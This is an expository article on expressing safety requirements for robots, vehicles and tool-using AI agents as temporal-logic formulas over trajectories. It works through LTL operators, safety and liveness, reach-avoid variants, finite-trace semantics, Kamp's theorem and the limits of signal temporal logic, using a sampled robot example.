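# Writing safety requirements for autonomous agents as quantified formulas over trajectories

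## Trajectories, predicates and quantifiers

A safety requirement for an autonomous agent usually begins as an ordinary sentence, such as "never hit anything and reach the goal". People rewrite the sentence as a logical formula so that a computer can check it. The formula is true or false of a *trajectory*, the sequence of states the agent passes through in one run. A formula meant to capture a requirement is called a *specification*. The agent can be a robot, a car, an aircraft or a language model that calls software tools. The formula contains tests on single states and expressions such as "for every" and "for some", which specify which states or things must pass the tests.

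### States and trajectories

A *state* describes the agent and its surroundings at one moment. A robot's state contains positions and speeds. A software agent's state is a log entry. For example, *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each step of a tool-using language model as the tool name, the call's arguments, the result and the step number.

A trajectory, also called a trace, run, execution or behaviour, is a sequence of states s0, s1, s2, .... A *finite* trajectory has a last state, sn, while an *infinite* one never ends. Infinite trajectories suit systems that should never stop, such as the operating systems Pnueli (1977) had in mind in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, where "halting is rather an abnormal situation". Tasks such as deliveries and bookings do end, so Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of work on language-model agents,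 define an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions.

A physical robot moves continuously, so somebody has to decide how to divide its motion into states. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, describe two common methods: recording a new state whenever a relevant fact changes, or sampling the motion at fixed intervals.

Suppose a robot drives along the line y = 0 at 2 m/s, and its position is sampled once a second. Obstacle A is at (5, 0.7) and obstacle B is at (8, −2), in metres. The robot must stay at least 1 m from both and must reach the goal region, x ≥ 9.5. The robot and obstacles are treated as points, so the distance to A is √((x − 5)² + 0.7²) and the distance to B is √((x − 8)² + 2²).

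| State | Time (s) | x (m) | Distance to A (m) | Distance to B (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0 | 0 | 5.05 | 8.25 |
| s1 | 1 | 2 | 3.08 | 6.32 |
| s2 | 2 | 4 | 1.22 | 4.47 |
| s3 | 3 | 6 | 1.22 | 2.83 |
| s4 | 4 | 8 | 3.08 | 2.00 |
| s5 | 5 | 10 | 5.05 | 2.83 |

These six states are the whole trajectory. None of them describes the robot at x = 5, which it passes halfway between s2 and s3.

### Predicates, atomic propositions and labels

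A *predicate* is a test that takes arguments and comes out true or false. For example, near(r, o) is a predicate with two arguments that means "the distance from robot r to object o is below 1 m". It gets a truth value once its arguments and a state are specified. In s2, near(r, A) is false because the distance is 1.22 m. Predicates for household robots can take the same form. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, uses on(b, T) for "book b is on table T", and *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for testing the safety of robots that run on large pretrained models, uses Nearby(Oven, PaperTowel).

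An *atomic proposition* is a named test, such as "collision", that takes no arguments and cannot be divided further in the logic. Tumova and colleagues use eight for a robot in an office building, including kitchen, charger, wifi (the robot is within range of the router) and epoxy (the robot is on a floor it should keep off).

The *labelling function* L, which is defined outside the logic, determines when a proposition is true. It is a rule or program that takes a state and returns the set of atomic propositions that are true in it. For the robot on the line, let L include "collision" whenever near(r, A) or near(r, B) is true, and "goal" whenever x is at least 9.5. Then L(s0) to L(s4) are all the empty set, and L(s5) is {goal}. The first five states have the same label although the robot's position differs in each, and the label for s2 omits the distance of 1.22 m. The name "collision" can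 also mislead, since L would mark a state where the robot is 0.9 m from an obstacle and has hit nothing.

Usage varies a little. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) defines an atomic proposition as a test on a state and an action together, which allows propositions such as "the robot is braking". The same paper treats a specification as the set of trajectories that satisfy the formula. This view is often more convenient. A formula divides all conceivable trajectories into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and two formulas that divide them identically express the same requirement.

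### "For every", "for some" and the temporal operators

Logic has two basic quantifiers. A statement with ∀ ("for every") is true when the test holds of everything in some range, and a statement with ∃ ("for some") is true when it holds of at least one thing in the range. Over a finite range, ∀ is a long "and" and ∃ is a long "or". Checking "In every state the distance to A is at least 1 m" therefore takes six comparisons with the table, and a single failure would make the statement false. If the range is empty, ∀ is true and ∃ is false, so every requirement of the form "for every obstacle..." holds automatically in a scene without obstacles.

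*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) uses short operators in place of quantifiers over states. Let p(k) mean that p holds at position k of the trajectory, and let i be the current position.

| Operator | Condition in words | Condition in symbols |
|---|---|---|
| next, X p | p holds in the state after the current one | p(i + 1) |
| eventually, F p | p holds now or in some later state | ∃k ≥ i: p(k) |
| always, G p | p holds now and in every later state | ∀k ≥ i: p(k) |
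| until, p U q | q holds now or in some later state, and p holds in every state from now up to, but not including, that one | ∃j ≥ i: q(j), and ∀k with i ≤ k < j: p(k) |

A trajectory satisfies a formula when the formula holds at s0. The table of distances supplies examples:

- X (x ≥ 4) is true at s1 and false at s0.
- F (distance to A below 2 m) is true at s0, s1, s2 and s3. At s4 it has become false, because the robot is past A and will not come back.
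- G (distance to B at least 2 m) is true at s0, though s4 meets the bound exactly, with nothing to spare.
- (distance to B above 3 m) U (distance to A below 2 m) is true at s0. The second test first succeeds at s2, and the first test succeeds at s0 and s1.

The until operator requires its second part to become true at some point, so a robot that always stayed more than 3 m from B but never approached A would violate the last formula.

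On a finite trajectory, the positions j and k stop at the last state, where X p is false by the usual convention because there is no next state. Some formulas therefore have a different meaning on finite trajectories. Tumova and colleagues write GF kitchen for a robot that should keep returning to the kitchen. The formula means that at every state, the robot is in the kitchen then or at some later state. On an infinite trajectory, this requires the robot to visit the kitchen infinitely often, but on a finite one it only requires the robot to finish there, because no state follows the last one.

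The placement of negation also matters. Writing ¬ for "not", ¬G p means that p is false at some point, while G ¬p means that p is never true. Experts sometimes confuse the two. Tumova and colleagues want their robot to avoid the epoxy floor, which requires G ¬epoxy, but their printed formula contains ¬G epoxy. A robot satisfies ¬G epoxy if it is off the epoxy at any one moment.

### Three things a quantifier can range over

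The quantifiers in the operators above range over the states of one trajectory. They are *state quantifiers*, whether they appear explicitly as "for every k" or implicitly in G and F.

An *object quantifier* ranges over the things in a scene, as in "for every obstacle o, the robot is at least 1 m from o". Here o ranges over A and B. In software, the quantifier ranges over data values in a log, as in Elkoussy and Perez's example, "every file read is eventually written back". *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) makes the common simplifying assumption that the same objects exist in every state.

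A *trajectory quantifier* ranges over whole runs, as in "for every trajectory the agent can produce". An LTL formula on its own concerns one trajectory, not the others the robot might have driven. *Computation tree logic* (CTL), which *SENTINEL* uses alongside LTL, has the symbols A for "on all paths" and E for "on some path". Some requirements involve comparing trajectories. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that must take the shortest route. One run shows whether the robot arrived, but checking whether a shorter route existed requires comparing that run with others.

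State and object quantifiers are easy to confuse because many requirements need both and their order matters. The robot comes closer than 2.5 m to every obstacle in some state (s2 and s3 for A, s4 for B), but it is never that close to every obstacle in the same state. So ∀o F (distance to o below 2.5 m) is true and F ∀o (distance to o below 2.5 m) is false. Pnueli listed the underlying rule in 1977. If all objects pass a test at the same moment, then each object passes it at some moment. The converse does not hold.

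Published formulas often leave a quantifier to the surrounding text. *EAST* (2026), a method for testing robots by injecting faults into a simulation, states collision avoidance as d(r_t, x_t^(j)) ≥ d_safe, which means that at time t the robot's distance from object j is at least the safe distance. The formula omits both "for every t" and "for every j". Readers must infer the first from the remark that requirements apply throughout execution, and the second from the phrase "with respect to object j".

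The term "first-order" adds to the confusion. A first-order formula quantifies over individual things, but the definition doesn't specify what those things are. If they are states, then G p written out as ∀k ≥ i: p(k) is already first-order, and so is the rest of LTL. Elkoussy and Perez instead call their language first-order because its variables stand for data values, and they leave the temporal operators as they are. The claim that a requirement needs first-order logic is therefore incomplete until its author says what the variables range over.

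### Propositional and first-order specifications

A *propositional specification* contains atomic propositions and temporal operators, and no variables for objects or data values. A *first-order specification* has such variables and quantifiers over them, or else spells out its quantifiers over states. With variables for objects, the clearance requirement of the robot on the line looks like this beside its propositional form:

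- Propositional: G ¬collision
- First-order, with a quantifier over objects: ∀o G ¬near(r, o)

Both formulas are true on the trajectory in the table, and they are equivalent for A and B because L marks "collision" exactly when one of the two obstacles is near. If a third obstacle, C, is added, the first-order formula covers it without any change, as long as C belongs to the range. The propositional formula also stays the same, but it ignores C until a programmer changes the labelling function, and the formula doesn't show whether that has happened. Separate propositions near_A and near_B would at least make the omission visible, because the formula G (¬near_A ∧ ¬near_B), where ∧ means "and", would have no part for C.

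Much current work is propositional. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) trains agents on a grid with the formula G ¬bomb, which has no variable to identify a particular bomb. A variable would add nothing here because the grid is fixed and each cell either is a bomb or is not.

### Where the practice comes from, and who writes the formulas

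The method was first used for computer programs. In his 1977 paper, Pnueli modelled a program as a set of states with a rule for moving between them, and defined F and G by the quantified conditions in the table above. He also remarked in passing that the framework covers programs that drive robots. *On the temporal analysis of fairness* (1980), which Pnueli wrote with Dov Gabbay, Saharon Shelah and Jonathan Stavi, added the until operator to express fairness between competing processes. By the time of Leslie Lamport's *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991), there was a "plethora" of temporal logics. Lamport returned to the single operator "forever" and applied it to statements about pairs of successive states. The specification language TLA+, which software engineers use to check designs, grew out of that logic.

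Researchers in robot planning adopted the idea in the 2000s. Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2005), in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots*, divided a robot's environment into regions, had a program search for a sequence of regions that satisfied a temporal formula, and converted the sequence into continuous motion. Their first examples of what such formulas express were reaching a goal and avoiding an obstacle. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025) counted 90 papers that used temporal logic to state a robot's properties, far more than used any other notation.

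Most people who write these formulas are still researchers. Sogokon and colleagues found in 2023 that requirements in industry were mostly careful prose, and that formal specification was largely confined to systems whose failure would be intolerable. Even for those systems, it can cover only a small part of the requirements. One project they describe, on unmanned aircraft, formalised three passages from the British Rules of the Air, a document of about 15,000 words. NASA's tool FRET aims to make formal specification easier by letting engineers write requirements in a restricted English with a fixed meaning and obtain temporal logic from them.

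Requirements for language-model agents come from new sources. Elkoussy and Perez have a program derive the rules for each test task from a correct reference run. In Quartey's thesis, a language model translates a person's instruction into a temporal formula that a robot uses to plan. Companies also set rules for their own agents. In *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, Pogorelec (2026) reported on 2 December that AWS Greenlight applies automated reasoning to block tool calls that violate a company's policies. Public interest in TLA+ had jumped in September, when Boris Cherny, the inventor of the programming tool Claude Code, mentioned that the AI model Opus could use it to find timing errors in code. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026), a long-time teacher of the language, welcomed the attention but warned against expecting too much of TLA+,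 because "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify".

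## Obstacle avoidance and goal reaching as formulas over states

The sentence "never hit anything and reach the goal" contains two requirements. Each has a short formula in the notation p(k), "p holds at position k":

- Avoidance: ∀i: ¬collision(i)
- Reaching: ∃j: goal(j)

The robot on the line satisfies both formulas. We have to check all six states to confirm avoidance, but s5 is enough to confirm that the robot reaches the goal, even though the other five states fail the goal test.

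One state is enough to show that avoidance is false. If obstacle A were at (4, 0.7), the distance in s2 would fall to 0.7 m, and avoidance would be false whatever the robot did from s3 onwards. Reaching is harder to rule out. By s4 the robot has failed the goal test five times, yet it arrives a second later. The two formulas mirror each other because violating avoidance means ∃i: collision(i), which is a reaching formula with a collision as its goal.

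Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, apply the same two patterns to a car in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 competition for driverless cars. Their avoidance formula requires that the ground the car covers, computed from its position and heading, never overlaps the ground obstacles cover. Their reaching formula requires the centre of the front bumper to be exactly at the checkpoint at some time. A sampled trajectory could easily miss this equality.

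An agent can avoid obstacles much more often than it reaches its goal. In the grid experiments of *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, one model trained without a formula avoided every bomb in 35.3% of its runs but reached a goal in 1.8%. About a third of its runs therefore avoided the bombs without reaching a goal.

### Safety and liveness

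Computer scientists call obstacle avoidance a *safety* property and goal reaching a *liveness* property. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, defined a safety property as one stating that "something will not happen" and a liveness property as one stating that "something must happen". His example of safety was that a process sending messages to another through a buffer must never add a message when the buffer is full. His example of liveness was that a program terminates if its input is correct.

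Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalize these descriptions in *Defining Liveness* by treating a property P as a set of infinite trajectories. Here, σ denotes an infinite trajectory, σ[i] its first i states, α any finite beginning, and β any infinite continuation.

- P is a safety property if ∀σ ∉ P ∃i ∀β: σ[i]β ∉ P. Every trajectory that violates P has a finite beginning that no continuation can rescue.
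- P is a liveness property if ∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P. Every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies P.

Avoidance is a safety property because a trajectory with a collision has a first collision, and the formula is false whatever states follow it. Reaching is a liveness property because any beginning can be extended with a goal state to satisfy it. The continuation β can be any sequence of states, including one the robot could not physically follow. Reaching is therefore a liveness property even for a robot with a flat battery, and that robot's log, however long, cannot by itself prove the formula false.

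"Never hit anything and reach the goal" belongs to neither class, but it is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is. Their proof is short, and this requirement, P, can serve as the example:

1. Take the smallest safety property that contains P, and call it S. Here S is avoidance, since any collision-free beginning could still continue to the goal.
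2. S contains some trajectories that are not in P, namely those that stay safe forever and never arrive. Call them the surplus.
3. Let L be the set of all trajectories except the surplus. Here L contains every trajectory that hits something or reaches the goal. The trajectories in both S and L are exactly those in P.
4. L is a liveness property. Suppose some finite beginning had no continuation in L. All its continuations would then be surplus, and removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P. But S was already the smallest.

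The safety and liveness parts need different proofs. A safety proof shows that a condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. A liveness proof needs a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, such as the number of grid cells left to the goal.

The split is not unique, because we get P by combining avoidance with either "reach the goal" or the weaker requirement L from the example. Alpern and Schneider showed that, as long as there are at least two possible states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. Asking whether a finite log is enough to prove that a requirement was violated is therefore more useful than asking whether the requirement has a "liveness part".

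### Engineers' safety requirements and deadlines

Engineers use "safety" for anything that prevents harm, whatever the form of the formula. Sogokon and colleagues point out that safety requirements in industry include reaching a target state, remaining stable, meeting deadlines and avoiding oscillations. Suppose a car must stop after a pedestrian steps into the road:

∀i: pedestrian(i) → ∃j ≥ i: stopped(j)

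Wongpiromsarn and colleagues call this pattern a *response*. An engineer would call it a safety requirement, but it is a liveness property by Alpern and Schneider's definition. A log that shows the car still moving a minute later does not violate the formula, because the car may stop after that. The formula leaves out the time limit that everybody assumes.

Adding a time limit changes the class of the formula. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a response within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety. For the robot on the line, "reach the goal within 4 seconds" is ∃j ≤ 4: goal(j), which is short for goal(0) ∨ goal(1) ∨ goal(2) ∨ goal(3) ∨ goal(4), where ∨ means "or". The last of these five tests fails at s4, so no continuation of the run can satisfy the requirement. With a limit of 5 seconds, the same run satisfies it.

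This argument assumes that time eventually reaches the deadline. An infinite trajectory could have all its states before the deadline if each interval between them were half as long as the one before. Henzinger handled this case by defining safety and liveness relative to the progress of time. Sampling once a second avoids the problem.

A deadline makes a violation detectable, but someone has to choose its length. A robot that arrives after 5 seconds violates a 4-second limit, and whether that matters depends on the reason for the limit.

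### Safe until the goal

Let safe(i) mean ¬collision(i). There are two common ways to combine avoidance with reaching:

- Always safe, and at the goal at some point: (∀i: safe(i)) ∧ (∃j: goal(j))
- Safe until the goal: ∃j: (goal(j) ∧ ∀i < j: safe(i))

Any trajectory that satisfies the "always safe" formula also satisfies the "until" formula, but the reverse does not hold. If the robot drives for one more second, to s6 at x = 12, and there is a new obstacle C at (12, 0.5), the robot is 0.5 m from C in s6. The "always safe" formula is then false, but the "until" formula is still true, with j = 5, because it contains no condition on states after the goal.

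The formulas can also treat the arrival state differently, because "i < j" excludes j. If C is at (10, 0.6) instead, s5 is both a goal state and a collision state, and the "until" formula accepts the trajectory. Control theorists often use a slightly stricter version. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) defines the reach-avoid task as arriving by a final time and staying safe up to and including the moment of arrival.

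| Run | Safe before the goal | Safe up to and including arrival | Always safe, and reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | true | true | true |
| Collision on arrival, C at (10, 0.6) | true | false | false |
| Collision a second after arrival, C at (12, 0.5) | true | true | false |
| Collision on the way, A at (4, 0.7) | false | false | false |

The term "reach-avoid" is ambiguous about whether safety must hold after the agent reaches the target. Sogokon and colleagues first write it as "Target within T time units, and Safe for all T time units", which includes the time after arrival. A remark on the same topic then describes a set of states to avoid "on its way" to the target, which leaves out the time after arrival.

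A similar problem arises in SPECTRL, a language for describing reinforcement-learning tasks such as "achieve goal ensuring safe". According to *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021), an infinite trajectory satisfies such a task if some finite beginning of it does. That beginning can end at the goal, so a later collision does not violate the task. *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (Subramanian, Roy and Bansal, 2026) uses SPECTRL and explains the "ensuring" part as obstacle avoidance "throughout the entire rollout" (run). That explanation is right only if the run stops at the goal, because the 2021 rule does not require the agent to avoid obstacles afterwards.

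The grid experiments with bombs used the "always safe" form, G ¬bomb ∧ F goal. The paper notes that (¬bomb) U goal would do as well, under three assumptions:

- The goal is terminal, so the episode ends there.
- The goal is not a bomb.
- Trajectories stop when the agent reaches the goal.

The assumption that the goal is not a bomb rules out a bomb in the arrival state. The other two assumptions ensure that neither the environment nor its record contains any states after arrival. All three are reasonable on this grid, where entering a goal cell ends the episode. They would fail for a delivery robot that has to drive home, and the "until" formula would allow a collision on the way back.

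Alpern and Schneider use the "until" formula as an example of a property with both a safety part and a liveness part. The safety part requires that no unsafe state come before the goal, and the liveness part requires that the system reach the goal. The safety part is useful alone when the goal is optional. Hirsch and colleagues work through a version with a time limit, in which the system must either reach its target safely or stay safe until the end.

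### Returning again and again, or arriving and staying

Some requirements need two state quantifiers, one inside the other, and their order changes the meaning. Take a robot and its charger:

- Recurrence: ∀i ∃j ≥ i: charger(j)
- Persistence: ∃j ∀i ≥ j: charger(i)

Each formula can be read as a game between a defender and an opponent who tries to prove it false. With recurrence, the opponent first picks a position i, and the defender answers with a visit to the charger at i or later, which can be a different visit for each i. With persistence, the defender must first pick a single position j, and the opponent then looks for a later state away from the charger.

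A robot that alternates forever between the charger and the kitchen satisfies recurrence because it always returns to the charger, but it violates persistence because it visits the kitchen again after every step j. A robot that drives to the charger and stays there satisfies both formulas.

Recurrence puts no limit on the time between visits. A robot that charges at positions 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on in its trajectory satisfies it, although a real battery would run out. The formula ∀i ∃j: i ≤ j ≤ i + 100 ∧ charger(j) requires that, at every position, the robot is at a charger or will reach one within 100 steps. Like other formulas with deadlines, it is a safety property.

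Infinite trajectories are easy to check when they repeat. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a robot in a building with six regions, C0 to C5, which must visit C5 infinitely often and go to C0 at some point after each "park" signal. One of their trajectories repeats the loop C0, C1, C2, C5, C4, C3 forever. Each lap includes both C5 and C0, so the trajectory meets both requirements. A robot that shuttles between C0 and C1 obeys every "park" signal but fails the first requirement because it never visits C5.

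A persistence formula requires a vehicle to eventually stay in a region for good, but allows it to enter and leave the region before then. Sogokon and colleagues classify *station keeping* as persistence, describing it as a liveness requirement to reach the neighbourhood of the station plus a safety requirement to remain there. To forbid the vehicle from leaving once it arrives, the specification needs a second formula, ∀i ∀k ≥ i: station(i) → station(k), alongside ∃j: station(j).

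A deadline simplifies persistence. Another of Sogokon and colleagues' examples is an oil drill whose bit can repeatedly stick and slip, which damages the pipes. They require the drill to enter a steady range of speeds within time T and remain in it: ∃j ≤ T ∀i ≥ j: steady(i). This is equivalent to ∀i ≥ T: steady(i), because a drill that is steady from some moment j ≤ T onwards is also steady from T onwards, and conversely one can choose j = T. The requirement therefore needs only one quantifier and is a safety property.

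*LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) classifies these patterns by how many of an infinite trajectory's finite beginnings must pass a test. In the table, a beginning passes if it ends in a state where p is true.

| Quantifier | Beginnings that must pass | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∀ | all | safety | never collide (p = safe) |
| ∃ | at least one | guarantee | reach the goal (p = goal) |
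| ∀∃ | infinitely many | recurrence | keep returning to the charger (p = charger) |
| ∃∀ | all but finitely many | persistence | arrive at the charger and stay (p = charger) |

A finite log can be enough to prove that the robot has violated "never collide" or satisfied "reach the goal". It is never enough to prove that the robot has satisfied or violated either of the two charger requirements, because what the robot does later could still lead to either result. More complicated requirements combine the four classes using "and", "or" and "not", and *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) describes a translation that turns any LTL formula into such a combination.

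### When a run ends or is cut off

Every log is finite, and some formulas no longer serve their purpose on a finite trajectory. As the kitchen example showed, recurrence then only requires the robot to finish in the right place. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* shows that persistence also reduces to "p is true in the last state". Whatever j the defender chooses, the opponent can point to the last state, sn, so p must be true there. No other state matters, because the defender can choose j = n.

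On a finite trajectory, "keep returning to the charger" and "arrive at the charger and stay" become the same requirement. An engineer who copies a patrol formula from a paper about infinite trajectories and runs it on one-hour logs checks only whether the robot ends at the charger. The version with a maximum gap of 100 states avoids this if i stops at n − 100. Otherwise the formula requires a visit near the end of the log even when the gap has not yet reached 100 states.

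"Next" needs a decision as well. Consider the rule "after a warning, the robot brakes in the next state", and suppose the log ends with a warning. Three conventions give three answers:

- The usual or *strong* next is false in the last state, so the run violates the rule.
- The *weak* next is true in the last state, so the warning does no harm.
- Alpern and Schneider extend a run that terminates by repeating its last state forever. The run then satisfies the rule at that point only if the robot was already braking when the warning came.

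A run that has ended also differs from one whose log was cut short. Suppose the robot's memory fills up and the log stops after s3, at x = 6. If we treat the log as a complete run, the robot failed to reach the goal, but if we treat it as the start of a longer run, the result is still open. *Runtime verification*, which means checking a system while it runs, treats the log as the start of an infinite run. A result is final only if every infinite continuation of the log gives the same result.

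| Requirement | s0–s3, complete | s0–s3, unfinished | s0–s5, complete | s0–s5, unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | true | open | true | open |
| Reach the goal | false | open | true | true |
| Reach the goal within 4 s | false | open | false | false |
| Safe until the goal | false | open | true | true |
| Keep returning to the goal | false | open | true | open |

An avoidance formula cannot be confirmed while a run is unfinished, however long the robot has driven without a collision. "Safe until the goal" is confirmed once the robot reaches the goal safely, which makes it convenient for tasks that end there.

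The bomb experiments use a stricter rule, under which a run violates the formula if it lacks the end marker that every complete run carries. This applies even if the formula is G ¬bomb and the agent never touched a bomb. The model that avoided bombs in 35.3% of its runs before training with that formula satisfied it in 49.9% afterward and hit a bomb in 47.0%. The remaining 3.1% may have been incomplete, since a complete run either hits a bomb or satisfies the formula.

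## Quantifiers over states compared with temporal operators

An engineer can write "never collide" as G ¬collision or as ∀i: ¬collision(i), and both formulas accept the same trajectories. Explicit quantifiers add no expressive power for this or any other requirement that combines only one-place tests, such as collision(i), with the order of the states. They do add expressive power when a requirement compares one state with another, for example a robot's position now with its position when an alarm sounded.

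### From temporal operators to quantifiers

The *standard translation* turns any LTL formula into a first-order formula about positions. Let T(φ, i) stand for the translation of "φ holds at position i". An atomic proposition p becomes p(i), and "and", "or", "not" and → stay as they are. The temporal operators become the quantified conditions that define them, now applied to whole formulas as well as single propositions:

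| Formula | Translation at position i |
|---|---|
| G φ | ∀j: j ≥ i → T(φ, j) |
| F φ | ∃j: j ≥ i ∧ T(φ, j) |
| X φ | ∃j: j > i ∧ ¬∃k (i < k < j) ∧ T(φ, j) |
| φ U ψ | ∃j: j ≥ i ∧ T(ψ, j) ∧ ∀k (i ≤ k < j → T(φ, k)) |

*A Hierarchy of Composition Procedures for Logic-Based Workflow Patterns* (Klimek, 2026) gives the same rules but uses a ready-made relation for "j comes immediately after i". The table defines that relation from the order alone, by requiring that j is later than i and that no position lies between them.

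Suppose a robot that enters a doorway must drive slowly until the way is clear, which in LTL is G (doorway → (slow U clear)). The translation starts at position 0 and works from the outside in:

1. T(G (doorway → (slow U clear)), 0)
2. ∀i ≥ 0: T(doorway → (slow U clear), i), by the rule for G
3. ∀i ≥ 0: doorway(i) → T(slow U clear, i), because the arrow stays and "doorway" is atomic
4. ∀i ≥ 0: doorway(i) → ∃j ≥ i: (clear(j) ∧ ∀k (i ≤ k < j → slow(k))), by the rule for U

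Each operator adds a fixed amount of text, so the translated formula is never much longer than the original. It also never needs more than three variable names, because the translation of an inner formula depends only on that formula's own position, which leaves the other two names free for reuse.

### Kamp's theorem

The reverse direction is much harder. Hans Kamp proved in 1968 that every first-order formula with one free variable has an equivalent temporal formula, provided the first-order language has only one-place predicates p(i), the comparisons i < j and i = j, the usual connectives, and quantifiers over positions. His temporal language has two operators, *until* and its mirror image *since*, where "p since q" means that q was true at some earlier position and p has held from then on. The theorem covers both numbered steps and continuous time.

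Most specification languages have temporal operators only for the present and future. In their 1980 paper on fairness, Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi showed that over the positions 0, 1, 2, ... the operator "until" is enough to express any first-order formula whose truth depends only on the current and later positions. A requirement on a whole trajectory is evaluated at s0, which has no earlier states, so LTL and this first-order language can express the same requirements on whole trajectories.

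Kamp's proof took more than 100 pages. Rabinovich (2014), in *A Proof of Kamp's Theorem*, gives a much shorter one, built on formulas that describe a trajectory as a series of landmarks. For example, "the robot picks up a parcel, later reaches the kitchen, and keeps the parcel upright in between" is

∃i ∃j > i: pickup(i) ∧ kitchen(j) ∧ ∀k (i < k < j → upright(k)).

A description of this kind converts directly into a chain of "until" operators, here F (pickup ∧ X (upright U kitchen)). Combining such descriptions with "and", "or" and ∃ gives descriptions of the same kind. Negation is harder because "no such series of landmarks exists" doesn't have this form. Most of the proof shows that one can rewrite it as a disjunction of such descriptions, provided the tests at and between the landmarks may themselves be temporal formulas.

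The forward-only result depends on time being divided into discrete steps. Rabinovich notes that over continuous time, no finite set of temporal operators has exactly the expressive power of the forward-looking first-order formulas. This limit doesn't affect an engineer who has already sampled a robot's motion, because the samples are discrete steps.

### The equivalent formula can be enormous

Kamp's theorem guarantees that an equivalent temporal formula exists, but not that anybody could write it down. Suppose two states must lead to the same decision whenever they show the same pattern on ten warning lights:

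∀i ∀j: (light1(i) ↔ light1(j)) ∧ ... ∧ (light10(i) ↔ light10(j)) → (brake(i) ↔ brake(j))

LTL has no variables for states, so a formula cannot refer back to state i when describing state j. The obvious LTL version therefore has one conjunct for each light pattern: G (pattern → brake) ∨ G (pattern → ¬brake). Ten lights require 1,024 conjuncts, and each additional light doubles the number.

Translating a first-order formula into a temporal one can increase its size even more. Kousha Etessami and Thomas Wilke extracted a family of first-order formulas from Larry Stockmeyer's doctoral thesis. The size of the n-th formula grows only in proportion to n, but the length of the shortest trajectory that satisfies it grows faster than any fixed stack of exponentials. The sequence 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, ..., in which each number is 2 to the power of the one before, also grows this fast, and its next number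 has 19,729 digits. A satisfiable temporal formula of size s always has a satisfying trajectory of length about 2ˢ or less. If the shortest trajectory has length N, an equivalent temporal formula must therefore have a size of at least about log₂ N, which still grows faster than any fixed stack of exponentials. *Formula size games for modal logic and μ-calculus* (Hella and Vilander, 2019) traces the argument to Stockmeyer's thesis.

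Converting a quantified formula into LTL can make it longer than any fixed-height tower of exponentials in its original length, even on finite trajectories. This worst case requires deeply nested quantifiers. Avoidance, response, recurrence and persistence requirements are about equally short in both notations.

### What neither language can express

Suppose a robot must report its location in every second state (s0, s2, s4 and so on), and reporting is optional in the others. No LTL formula expresses this requirement, and by Kamp's theorem, neither does any first-order formula that uses only one-place predicates and the order of states.

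To see why, consider infinite runs in which p is true in every state except sₖ. Such a run meets the requirement when k is odd and violates it when k is even. An LTL formula with n next operators has the same truth value on all of these runs with k > n, because the next operators reach at most n steps ahead and the other operators cannot distinguish a long stretch of identical states from one that is one state longer. The requirement's truth value changes each time k increases by one, so no LTL formula is equivalent to it.

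The formula p ∧ G (p → XX p) forces p at every even position, but it also restricts the odd ones. A robot that reports at positions 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, ... violates the formula, because the report at position 1 requires another at position 3. The difficulty is leaving the odd positions free. Strict alternation, which makes p false at every odd position, can be expressed as p ∧ G (p → X ¬p) ∧ G (¬p → X p).

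The practical remedy is to count outside the logic by having the labelling function mark the even states, so that G (even → p) is enough. Another remedy is to allow addition on positions and write ∀i: p(i + i), but addition is not part of the language covered by Kamp's theorem.

### Comparing values at different states

The requirement "the robot never reverses" can be written as ∀i: x(i) ≤ x(i + 1), where x is the robot's position along its line and i ranges over every state except the last. Kamp's theorem does not apply because the formula compares values from two states. Propositions such as "x is at least 4" would still miss some reversals. Even with one for every whole metre, a robot that backs up from 4.6 m to 4.3 m satisfies the same propositions before and after.

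*Signal temporal logic* (STL) is the usual language for numerical signals such as speeds and voltages. It adds time limits to the temporal operators, so that F[0,10] means "at some time in the next 10 time units" and G[0,8] means "throughout the next 8". Mandrioli, Yadav and Bianculli (2026) point out in *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification* that an STL test can compare a signal only with a constant or with another signal at the same time. Such a test cannot identify a local maximum, because that requires comparing a value with the values just before and after it.

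Bakhirkin, Ferrère and colleagues (2018), in *The First-Order Logic of Signals*, illustrate the limit with a stabilisation requirement. Whenever a control signal b switches on, a second signal f must come within 0.5 of the value 5 in at most 10 time units and stay there for at least 8. Writing ↑b for "b switches on", this is an ordinary STL formula:

G (↑b → F[0,10] G[0,8] |f − 5| ≤ 0.5)

The level where the signal will settle is often unknown in advance. For example, a drone that changes flight mode may have to level off, but the height may not matter. The requirement then needs an unknown level in place of the number 5, and that level can differ each time b switches on. No STL formula expresses this.

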